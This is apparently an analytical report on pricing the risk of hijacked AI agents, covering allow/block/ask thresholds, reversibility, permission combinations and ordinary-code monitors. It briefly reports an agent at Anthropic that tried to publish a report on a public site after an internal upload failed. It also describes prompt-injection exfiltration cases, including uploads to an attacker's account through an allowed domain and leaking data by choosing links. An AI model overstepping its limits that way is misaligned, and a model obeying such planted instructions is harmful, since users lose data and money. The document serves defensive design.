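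When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false. Tests of detectors for hijacked agents tend to hide this because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also tested detectors of their own. One ranked an attacked session as more suspicious than a session without a successful attack 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, and at an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be.

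The false block rate also depends on the subject of a user's legitimate material. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with a near-perfect score on ordinary test data still blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so most users would see a lower rate, though an accounts department that often writes about payment fraud might not.

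But an alarm can be worth acting on even when it is almost certainly false. In the $20,000 example, catching one attack takes about 11,100 reviews, which cost around $5,600. The reviewer also stops 222 legitimate payments, which costs another $1,100. The total is about a third of the loss prevented.

Now suppose an automatic filter with the same error rates checks each payment at almost no cost. An alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 223. Allowing the payment would then lose about $85 on average. Asking the good reviewer would lose nearly $5, assuming that person's errors are unrelated to the filter's. Blocking is best, even though the payment is more than 99% likely to be legitimate. If the filter raises no alarm, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 98,000, and allowing the payment is best.

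Human reviewers also have trouble catching rare attacks, because someone who sees thousands of legitimate payments for every bad one may stop reading the approval prompts.

### When *q* is only a guess

One objection to the rule is that hardly anyone knows *q*. Suppose the invoice assistant makes 1,000 payments a year and is attacked ten times, and each successful attack causes one payment. Using the attack success rates in the earlier table of yearly risk, which run from 0.1% to 5.83%, *q* is then between 1 and 58 in 100,000. Forged invoices without planted instructions would raise *q* further.

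The usual reply is *sensitivity analysis*, checking whether the best response changes across the plausible values. Asking is better than allowing when *q* is above (*c* + *fB*)/(*dL* + *fB*), and blocking is better than asking when *q* is above ((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*)/((1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *d*)*L*). The table gives these thresholds as bad payments per 100,000.

| Loss from a bad payment | Catch rate | Allow below | Ask between | Block above |
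|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 and 219 | 219 |
| $20,000 | 13.6% | 22.1 | 22.1 and 25.5 | 25.5 |
| $200,000 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 and 22.0 | 22.0 |
| $200,000 | 13.6% | 2.2 | 2.2 and 2.5 | 2.5 |

For a $20,000 loss and a good reviewer, asking is best over nearly the whole range from 1 to 58. Allowing is slightly better at the bottom of the range, but asking there costs the user only 42 cents more per payment. With the weak reviewer, the best response switches from allowing to blocking within the range, and allowing at the top would lose about $6.60 per payment. A better estimate of *q* is therefore worth much more to someone with a weak reviewer.

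If the decision can't wait for better data, the right estimate of *q* is the probability-weighted average of its plausible values, because the value of each response changes linearly with *q*. Someone who is 90% sure that *q* is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, should act as if it were about 11 in 100,000. Using only the most likely figure would understate the risk by a factor of about eleven.

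The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to *q*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how accurate they had to be before they would usually act alone. Some needed just over 50% accuracy, while others would have handed over most decisions even at 100%. Telling GPT-5-mini how bad a mistake was compared with asking, and allowing it more reasoning, raised its share of correct choices between acting and asking from 64.7% to 87.1%. None of these tasks involved an attacker, and a hijacked agent's confidence would be even less useful. An attacker who learns which payments pass without review can also change *q* by imitating them.

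### Losses too large to average

Expected value is a good guide for someone who can absorb the losses. If a theft loses $200,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of thefts, asking is worth $2.40 per payment, or $24,000 over 10,000 payments. There is still a 9.5% chance that at least one theft in those 10,000 payments gets past the reviewer. A large company could accept that risk, but a single $200,000 loss might force a small one to close.

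Economists represent this caution, called *risk aversion*, by giving extra weight to losses that take a large share of someone's wealth. One common version uses the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of it is as bad as doubling it is good. For a business with $250,000, a $20,000 loss then counts as about $20,800, but a $200,000 loss counts as about $402,000. Asking is still better than blocking, by 38 cents per payment. For a business with $210,000, the $200,000 loss counts as about $639,000, and blocking is best. The logarithm is only a convention, and a more cautious owner would start blocking sooner.

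A spending cap is often simpler. If the assistant can pay out no more than $2,000, allowing a payment is worth $4.80, and even the good reviewer isn't worth asking. The user then pays larger bills by hand. The cap has to apply to total spending over some period, because otherwise an attacker could split a theft into many small payments.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a limit on total estimated risk, rather than on money. Their program added up the estimated risk of the actions it had let through in a task and stopped allowing actions directly once the total reached the limit. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with serious harm rose from 7.02% to 11.82%, because the program used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

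### Losses that fall on other people

*L* should include everyone's losses, not just the company's. Suppose the bank would refund $15,000 of a stolen $20,000. The company would then lose only $5,000, so allowing a payment would be worth $4.50 to it, compared with $4.35 for asking the good reviewer, and it would allow the payments. With the bank's loss included, allowing is worth $3.00 and asking is worth $4.20, so the company should ask.

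An action can be unfair even when the total counts everyone's expected gains and losses. The gym customer whom an assistant removed from a waiting list had not agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the assistant, yet the convenience to enough users could outweigh that customer's loss in the total. Calculating the expected loss separately for each group would at least show who bears it. Expected value cannot settle whether those people must consent, be compensated or be completely protected, because that is a question of fairness.

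### Harms without a price, and hard limits

An attacker may want the user's medical records rather than money. Elkan notes that losses can be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but they must be on the same scale as the benefits for the formula to work. In the example, allowing and blocking are equally good when *L* is about $50,000, so the user can judge whether a leak would be worse than losing that much instead of putting an exact price on it. If it clearly would be, the program shouldn't allow the action without review. This comparison doesn't work for someone who thinks no sum of money could make up for the harm.

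A designer can set limits that no benefit overrides. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts the harm from interruptions, mistakes and lost privacy from an agent's benefits, but holds that no benefit can make up for a lack of authorization. If authorization is unknown, the agent may ask for it but may not act. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a model to choose whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. An operator can adjust the threshold between executing and asking, but this never overrides a refusal. Refusals still depend on the model's judgement, so it can fail to refuse an action that it should.

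Gu and Zhu instead enforce the limit in ordinary code. Each approval permits one software release and is then used up, so releases can never outnumber approvals, provided that the code tracks the real system correctly and nothing bypasses it. This holds for every sequence of proposals the model might make, whereas expected value describes only the average. The guarantee does not cover a permitted message that happens to contain a secret.

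A hard limit should name an action rather than an outcome. "Never leak a medical record" in effect makes *L* infinite, which would forbid any action with the slightest chance of causing a leak, so an agent with access to the records could hardly do anything. "Never attach a file from the medical folder" forbids much less, and the user can calculate what it costs. If the user would have had the assistant send such a file twice a year, at a benefit of $5 each time, the rule costs them $10 a year.

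## How should reversibility and blast radius be priced?

The rule for allowing, blocking or asking uses a single number, *L*, for the loss when an action serves an attacker. But a theft that the user notices in time may cost only a call to the bank, while the same theft unnoticed costs the whole sum. Three quantities account for the difference:

- *u* is the chance that someone notices the damage and undoes it in time.
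- *R* is the cost of the repair.
- *H* is the harm if the damage stands.

The average loss is then

*L* = *uR* + (1 − *u*)*H*.

### What a 24-hour hold is worth

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $20,000 if it stands, or $200 in staff time if someone cancels it. If the money leaves at once and nobody can recall it, *u* is 0 and *L* is $20,000. Now suppose the program holds every payment for 24 hours, and the user spots and cancels four in five of the bad ones. *L* falls to 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $20,000, or $4,160.

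The hold saves $15,840 per bad payment, but it delays all the legitimate ones too. If 1 payment in 10,000 is bad, the saving averages $1.58 per payment, so the hold is worth having if a day's delay costs less than that. In general, if the hold raises *u* by Δ*u* and delaying a legitimate payment costs *D*, the hold pays when

*q*Δ*u*(*H* − *R*) > (1 − *q*)*D*.

Delaying payment by a day does almost no harm when a bill is due in three weeks. Delaying a hotel deposit might lose the room, so the program should exempt such payments from the hold and check them some other way. The saving also depends on *q*. Over the range used earlier, from 1 to 58 bad payments in 100,000, it runs from 16 cents to $9.19 per payment.

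Ignoring the cost of delay, allowing a held payment is worth about $4.58, compared with $4.20 for asking the good reviewer. But someone still has to review held payments, just as with approval prompts. If the user spots only 13.6% of the bad ones, like the weak reviewer, *L* falls only to about $17,300 and the hold saves 27 cents. Unlike a prompt, a hold lets the user check a day's payments in one sitting and allows time for new information to arrive, such as a query from the real supplier.

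However, attackers can choose when to act. A payment made on Friday evening would clear a 24-hour hold before anyone came back to work, so the hold should probably count only working hours. A hijacked agent also must not be able to release the hold or delete the bank's alert from the inbox.

### When an undo leaves damage behind

One action can have several effects, and each needs its own *u*. If the hijacked assistant also emailed the attacker a confidential contract, and the leak does $3,000 of harm, *L* with the hold is $7,160, because cancelling the payment doesn't reduce the harm from the leak.

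*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the user or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted file with no copy fails the first requirement. A completed bank transfer usually fails the second, because the bank has to cooperate. A sent email fails the third, even if the sender can delete it from the server, because the recipient may have read it.

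Restoring the old state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let another writer change the file, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Putting back the saved copy erased the other writer's work. A rule that restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit preserved that work, but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created could erase a row someone had since added, and the database would then look exactly as it did before the agent acted.

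If an action can't be undone exactly, a second action, such as a refund or a cancellation message, may make up for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. If the task fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive. Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on *H*. Spending $200 makes sense to recover $20,000 but not to recover $30, so for small payments *L* is the sum lost.

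Few agents can undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could reverse a payment or a deletion. An "undo" button can therefore give users false confidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview dialog that shows which steps the program can and can't restore. The dialog seems worth copying, because a user who overestimates *u* will allow too much.

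### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that someone who makes an irreversible choice loses something valuable when better information is on its way. Someone who builds on a wilderness gives up the ability to respond to later news about what it was worth, which they would have kept by waiting. A calculation that treats the choice as now or never leaves out the value of that ability, called *option value*. The result holds even for someone who isn't risk-averse and cares only about the average outcome.

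Suppose an invoice arrives from a new supplier, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent. Paying today would lose about $15 on average and refusing is worth $0, so a user who had to decide today should refuse. But the colleague who placed the order is back tomorrow and would expose 95% of forgeries. If a day's delay costs $1, waiting and then paying unless the colleague objects is worth

0.999 × $5 − 0.001 × 0.05 × $20,000 − $1 ≈ $3.00.

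The assistant should therefore wait, although neither paying nor refusing today is worth anything close to $3.

Waiting has option value only if useful information will arrive in time and the user will act on it. If the colleague never looks at the invoice, the delay costs $1 and achieves nothing. The action must also still be worth taking tomorrow, so attackers can discourage waiting by inventing a deadline. Sublime Security found $88,000 invoices that offered an expiring 10% discount. Waiting would cost $8,800 if the offer were genuine. If the controller accepts the deadline as real, and a day's wait would expose four in five frauds, they should wait only if the chance of fraud is above about 12%. But an urgent discount from an unfamiliar sender should considerably raise their estimate of that chance, and they have no reason to trust the deadline.

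In an emergency, waiting can be the irreversible choice. An agent that sees money leaving an account should freeze the account at once, because a person can unfreeze it later but may never get the money back.

### Measuring and shrinking the blast radius

*L* describes one action, but a hijacked agent may take several. The blast radius depends on what the agent can access with its *credentials*, which are passwords, keys or digital tokens. The person setting the permissions can list the accounts the agent can enter, the data it can read, the money it can move and the people it can contact or affect. The list has to include indirect access. An assistant that reads the user's mail can also read the password reset links that other services send there, so its blast radius may include accounts that nobody meant to connect.

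OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a product with a potentially large blast radius. The product lets agents trade cryptocurrency from a customer's account with no built-in loss limit, leaving customers to set limits on their own subaccounts. A customer who gives the agent a separate subaccount holding $500 can lose only that amount, while one who connects the main account may risk everything in it.

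Each of the common ways to limit damage changes a different part of *L*.

| Measure | Effect on the loss | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Lowers *H* | The user pays larger bills by hand |
| Hold | Raises *u* if someone checks | Payments arrive later |
| Short-lived credentials | Lower *H* by limiting how long a thief can use them | Users log in more often, and long tasks may stop |
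| Drafts | Prevent outside effects until a person sends the draft | A person has to read and send each one |
| Snapshots | Raise *u* and lower *R* for files and databases | They take storage, and restoring one can erase later work |
| Sandbox | Keeps *H* close to zero inside it | The agent can't pay or send anything real |

The savings from the cap and the hold overlap. The $2,000 cap considered earlier saves $1.80 per payment by itself. If one bill in twenty is above the cap, paying those by hand costs an average of 25 cents per bill, so the cap is worth using. But with the cap in place, the 24-hour hold saves only 14 cents per payment instead of $1.58. A user with the cap should probably skip the hold unless delaying payments costs almost nothing.

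A draft only helps if the person who sends it reads it properly. Sending every draft unread adds a step without reducing the risk.

Snapshots use few resources but can reverse few of an agent's actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of a file, setting or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it. It requires human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, because a snapshot can't reverse a sent email or a request to another company's service. Even for local files, the conditions for using a snapshot can be hard to meet. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and found 59 occasions when an agent added text to a file. The conditions for a private snapshot held in only 15 of them, though the simulated restoration was exact in all 15. Someone also has to notice the damage before the system deletes the snapshot.

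A sandbox moves the decision to the point where results leave it. For example, copying a rewritten program from the sandbox to the company's live website is an action with its own *L*.

### Severity scales

Putting a dollar value on every possible action would take too long, so developers and researchers sort actions by severity. Anthropic grades the harm in its coding agent's sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic uses a second scale for how explicitly the user asked for the action, so that harm the user requested doesn't count as the agent's mistake.

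The scale is useful for ranking sessions, but its scores can't replace *L*. Suppose a 4 costs $500, a 7 costs $20,000 and a 10 costs $50 million. An action that always scores 7 has the same average score as one that scores 4 half the time and 10 half the time, but the first loses $20,000 on average and the second about $25 million. The scale also combines reversibility and blast radius in one number, and its top anchor is a company-wide disaster, so it's unclear how to score a private person's loss of their savings.

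Research taxonomies usually treat reversibility separately. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with three categories for actions in phone apps: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. Twelve experts in AI and interface design agreed in workshops that these categories were too simple. Some messaging apps let a sender withdraw a message only within a couple of minutes. Cancelling an order is easy before it ships and harder afterwards. A reversed action can also leave notifications or confirmation emails behind. In the formula, *u* falls and *R* rises over time, so a single label for an action can become wrong within an hour.

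Plain categories are easier for users to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used four: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, and access private information. Yan derived them by asking what type of action a tool performs, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. The categories leave out size, so a $30 payment to the window cleaner and an $88,000 payment to a stranger both count as spending money. A user would also need at least a spending cap.

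People seem to agree more easily about what an action does than about whether it can be undone. Three annotators independently labelled 120 tools for Yan, and their agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two questions, where 1 is perfect. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on a five-class scale, from read-only tools to actions nobody can undo, such as disclosure to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with help from an AI model. Only 75 matched the drafts, while 67 tools were rated harder to undo and six easier. The comparison is rough, because Yan's annotators worked independently and Sufi was checking the project's own drafts. But the disagreements involved real ambiguities, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

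Tool makers' labels are not enough to determine how reversible an action is. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a maker mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their five classes, and the result differed from their draft classification in 118 of 481 cases. The labels also don't show how long an action can be reversed or what reversing it costs.

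The score for an action also depends on its context. Programmers use a command called a push to upload code to a shared store, or repository. Anthropic notes that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code lands, and its automated reviewer now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A colleague can easily reverse a bad push to a private repository, but strangers may copy code from a public one within minutes. If that code contains a password, the company can change the password, so *R* is modest, but if the code itself is the secret, *u* is close to zero.

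After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent at Anthropic tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt. The report was the same in both attempts, so a score based only on the file would not have reflected the danger.

### What incidents in 2026 cost

Few public cases give enough detail to estimate *L*. In one of the better documented cases, Meta used an AI-assisted support tool to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool failed to check that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. Attackers could therefore get a password reset link for someone else's account, and log in if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which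 an attacker tells the support bot to link the account to a new address.

The attackers used the tool directly, so this was not an indirect prompt injection, and Meta blames a bug in separate code. The incident still shows how large the blast radius can be when an agent can access other people's accounts. A filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, while Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher figure. The filing is the better source, but even its number may be too high, because Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound that could include owners who had reset their own passwords.

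Meta could undo some of the damage quickly. On the day it discovered the attacks, it switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made affected users prove their identity before they could log in again. But according to the filing, the breach occurred on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, so attackers may have had access for up to 44 days. The accounts contained private messages and dates of birth, and Meta did not know what, if anything, the intruders had read. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers took some short account names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. That figure covers a few unusually valuable names, so it can't be used to estimate what an ordinary account is worth.

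Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, but it is unclear how much of the loss was due to an AI tool they used. Constantin (2026) summarises the company's account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. On 20 October the attackers used an engineer's compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five online wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, too quickly for a daily check of payments to catch in time, then moved on to other currencies.

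In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a security company, said that the other steps needed no AI and that one of them relied on an overly broad deployment permission. The AI tool's share of the $6.3 billion loss should therefore be the loss multiplied by the chance that the theft would have failed without the tool. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance, but even if it were one in ten, the tool's share would be $630 million. Short-lived credentials might have helped if the thieves had stolen them days before using them, although attackers who controlled the developers' machines could perhaps have obtained new ones.

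By late November, the companies that issue some of the stolen tokens had frozen about $2.85 billion of them, or 45% of the total stolen, according to The Express Tribune's *Binance says 'withdrawal recovery work' complete after $6.3 billion crypto heist* (2026). Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. Frozen tokens still have to be recovered, and Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that Binance would not confirm how much it had received back. The exchange also stopped withdrawals for two days, and customers took out a net $4.7 billion when it reopened. That money belonged to the customers, so only the business that left with it counts as a loss.

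These cases are a poor basis for estimating a typical loss. Thefts of billions make the news, while a small firm that loses $4,000 through its assistant may never tell anyone. Breach notices like Maine's record how many people were affected but not how much money they lost. Fake invoices show what criminals asked for, not what anyone paid. We know least about *u*, because estimating it requires a count of the bad actions that people reversed in time, and those rarely become public. A company can at least measure its own *u* by having the assistant schedule a few test payments to an account the company controls and counting how many its staff cancel before the hold ends.

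## What should be ruled out when the attacker chooses the action?

The rule for allowing, blocking or asking uses a fixed *q* for each kind of action, where *q* is the chance that a proposed action serves an attacker. A fixed rate works for an agent's own mistakes, which occur in each kind of action roughly in proportion to how often the agent takes it, but it fails for hijacking because the attacker chooses the action.

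Suppose the invoice assistant takes 10,000 actions a year, ten of them international transfers, and one action a year goes wrong. If the cause is random error, the chance *q* that a given international transfer is bad is 1 in 10,000, the same as for any other action. If the cause is a hijacking, and an international transfer is the most profitable action available, the attacker will choose that. The assistant then makes eleven international transfers, one of them bad, so *q* is 1 in 11. If the user responds by blocking international transfers, the attacker switches to domestic payments, and *q* rises for those.

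So *q* depends on the permissions, and an estimate made under one set of rules can be badly wrong under another. A rule that lets payments under $2,000 through without review will attract fraudulent payments of $1,999.

### A game in which the defender moves first

Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. One side commits to a policy, and the other observes it and picks the best response. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) compares such games with games where both sides move at once. The Stackelberg version suits agents because the permissions are in place before the malicious email arrives, and an attacker can often install the same product and study it. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tests defences on that assumption. Its strongest attackers know every defence and the order they run in, and can learn whether a filter caught their text and which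 tools the agent then called.

Moving first can deter an attacker who has something to lose. In an *inspection game*, an inspector decides whether to check someone who is deciding whether to break a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a simple version with a cost of inspecting, a chance of catching the offender, a fine and a criminal profit. Let *s* be the share of payments that someone reviews, *d* the catch rate, *G* the offender's gain and *F* the penalty. An offender then makes (1 − *sd*)*G* − *sdF* on average, and the crime stops paying once

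*sd* > *G*/(*G* + *F*).

A dishonest employee who could steal $20,000, but would lose a job and reputation worth $100,000 if caught, is deterred when the chance of being caught is above one sixth. If reviewers catch 90% of the fraudulent payments they check, reviewing one payment in five is enough, because it gives an 18% chance of being caught. An anonymous stranger has almost nothing to lose, so review would deter them only if it caught nearly every attempt.

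*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) is about an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. It describes a result by the game theorist Michael Maschler, in which the inspector commits to a random inspection rate that the other party can verify. The other party then always obeys the rules, but only while inspections remain. An attacker who times a payment for Friday evening exploits a similar gap in inspection.

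Each attempt costs the attacker very little. If a malicious email hijacks the assistant 0.4% of the time and a reviewer misses 10% of bad payments, an attempt to steal $20,000 earns $8 on average. If sending the email costs one cent, the attacker loses money on average only when the most the assistant can send a stranger is below $25. Attacks will therefore continue, and the defender has more control over what a successful one can reach than over how many are attempted.

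The main alternative is to repair weaknesses as they are found. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when that is enough. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works, and every repair works and lasts. The chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 5%, that chance is below 1% after 225 rounds.

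The result changes when the set of attacks keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer inputs or gain new tools. Testers may eventually fix each attack and still face at least one unfixed attack at every moment. The list of permitted actions grows only when somebody adds to it, which is a good reason to put the firmest limits on actions rather than on wording.

### The price of a new permission

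Let *h* be the chance that an attacker hijacks the agent at least once in a year. Let *W*(*S*) be the largest loss the attacker could then cause with the set of permitted actions *S*, in any order and combination, before someone stops the agent. If the attacker always does the worst thing available, the expected yearly loss is *hW*(*S*). Adding a permission *a* therefore costs

*h*[*W*(*S* with *a*) − *W*(*S*)],

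which is the hijacking probability times the rise in the worst reachable loss. The permission is worth granting if its yearly benefit is greater.

Suppose the assistant faces ten attacks a year and each succeeds 0.4% of the time, so *h* is 4%. It can pay out $2,000 before anyone notices a theft. Raising that limit to $20,000 increases the worst loss by $18,000, at an expected cost of $720 a year. If one in twenty of the assistant's 1,000 bills a year exceeds the old limit, the higher limit saves at most 50 manual payments, worth $250, so the user should keep the lower limit. Permission to book meeting rooms, which would let an attacker waste another $100, has an expected cost of only $4 a year. Adding a second payment method under the same total limit costs nothing, because the attacker still can't take any more money.

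Some permissions also change *h*. Letting the assistant look up suppliers on the web does no damage by itself, but it gives strangers another place to plant text. If *h* rises from 4% to 6%, the permission costs 2% of the worst loss, or $40 a year with the lower payment limit and $400 with the higher one. A higher payment limit may also raise *h* by making the assistant a more attractive target.

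The formula is deliberately pessimistic. A thief wants money and gains nothing by deleting the user's calendar, even if that would hurt the user more than a theft. Someone who expects only thieves could replace *W* with the user's loss from the action that is most profitable for a thief, but would then have no protection against a vandal or a vengeful former employee.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

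Because *W* covers combinations, the damage a new permission could add depends on what the agent can already do. Payments aside, suppose the assistant reads strangers' mail and the user is considering giving it two more permissions, access to a folder of confidential contracts and the ability to email anyone. A hijacker who could only send email might do $500 of damage with spam in the user's name. One who could only read the contracts could do nothing with them, but one who could do both could leak them, causing a further $30,000 in damage.

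| Added permissions | Worst loss | Yearly cost if *h* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Read the contracts | $0 | $0 |
| Send email | $500 | $20 |
| Both | $30,500 | $1,220 |

An administrator who assesses the requests separately would estimate their combined cost at $20 a year, but the true figure is $1,220. This could easily happen, because different people often approve access to a folder and access to a mail server.

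In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes most data theft of this kind to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He argues that users who combine tools can be safe only if they avoid having all three together. He dismisses filters that stop 95% of attacks because an attacker will look for the other 5%.

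The trifecta covers only theft of data. An attacker who gets the assistant to pay a false invoice needs no secret to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such actions too. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
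- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or subject to some other reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three. It could lose A by reading mail only from trusted senders, although a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox would still get through. It could lose B by working without the user's accounts, but then it couldn't pay bills. Or it could lose C by preparing payments for a person to approve.

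An agent can sometimes change properties partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Text planted on a web page could still corrupt the agent's work, but could not make it send anything out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available because it adds changes of state to the trifecta. Willison also pointed out that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of A and C as safe, since an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that edits a public website after reading visitors' comments might publish a fraudster's bank details. Meta warns that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive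 privileges, and that a design which follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also ignores amounts, so it treats an assistant with a $50 limit the same as one with a $50,000 limit.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate externally. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describe several leaks through channels that a developer had approved. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to listed web domains, but the list included Anthropic's own. PromptArmor planted instructions that made the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account. In another case, the Claude chatbot could follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's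 name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts ChatGPT's outbound requests. It tries to stop injections from sending data out, but does not remove them from the text ChatGPT reads. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three parts of the trifecta to remove without making the product far less useful. The mode still disables some functions, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that losing them is worthwhile mainly for people at elevated risk.

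### Enforcing the limits in ordinary code

A limit written into the agent's prompt is only more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's. A *reference monitor* is ordinary code outside the model that checks every action against a fixed policy. The policy can be a set of *capabilities*, or narrow permissions. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a design proposal, says a capability should specify the tool, the resources it may touch, the permitted range of each parameter, when the capability is valid and whether a person must approve. A capability is *task-bound* if the program issues it for one task and withdraws it afterwards.

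*Taint tracking* records whether the session has read untrusted content, so that later actions face stricter checks if it has. With all three in place, the invoice assistant would work as follows.

1. The user asks the assistant to settle whatever is due. Before it reads any mail, the program issues a capability to pay accounts on the supplier list, up to $2,000 in total, until midnight. The assistant cannot edit the list.
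2. The assistant opens the mail, and the program marks the session as tainted.
3. The attacker's invoice claims that the user has approved it, and the assistant proposes paying $1,900 to a new account.
4. The monitor converts the details of the proposal to a standard form, so that an unusual spelling or a second payee hidden in one field can't slip past the next check.
5. The monitor looks for the account on the supplier list, doesn't find it and blocks the payment. The claim of approval makes no difference, because the monitor never reads the email.
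6. The hijacked assistant proposes emailing a bank statement to the attacker. No capability covers that, so the monitor blocks it too.
7. The assistant proposes adding a false note to the monthly accounts. It has permission to write there, but the session is tainted, so the program asks the user first.

Tainting the whole session works poorly here because the assistant reads strangers' mail at the start of every task. Every session would be tainted, and the program would ask about every note. A finer version labels individual values, so the program can trust an account number from the supplier list but not one from an invoice, even in the same session. This is harder to build because the program has to track each value through whatever the model writes.

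CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, takes a similar approach. It derives the steps of the task and the permitted flow of data from the user's request alone, so the email can supply an amount but can't add a step. It then checks capabilities at each tool call.

### Results with real models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared such monitors with defences that rely on a model. Its test environment had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including email, files, databases and industrial controls. A separate program judged each run by its effects, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out an action that the user's request did not authorise.

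They ran two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack runs and 78 ordinary runs for each defence. The first three defences were a warning in the prompt; *spotlighting*, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it; and a detector that used the same model as a classifier. The other four were monitors of increasing strictness. The simplest checked only which tool the model called. The next two also checked the details of the call, but only the second protected against disguised details. The strictest used task-bound capabilities and stopped confidential data from leaving.

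| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Naive checks of details | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
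| Hardened checks of details | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
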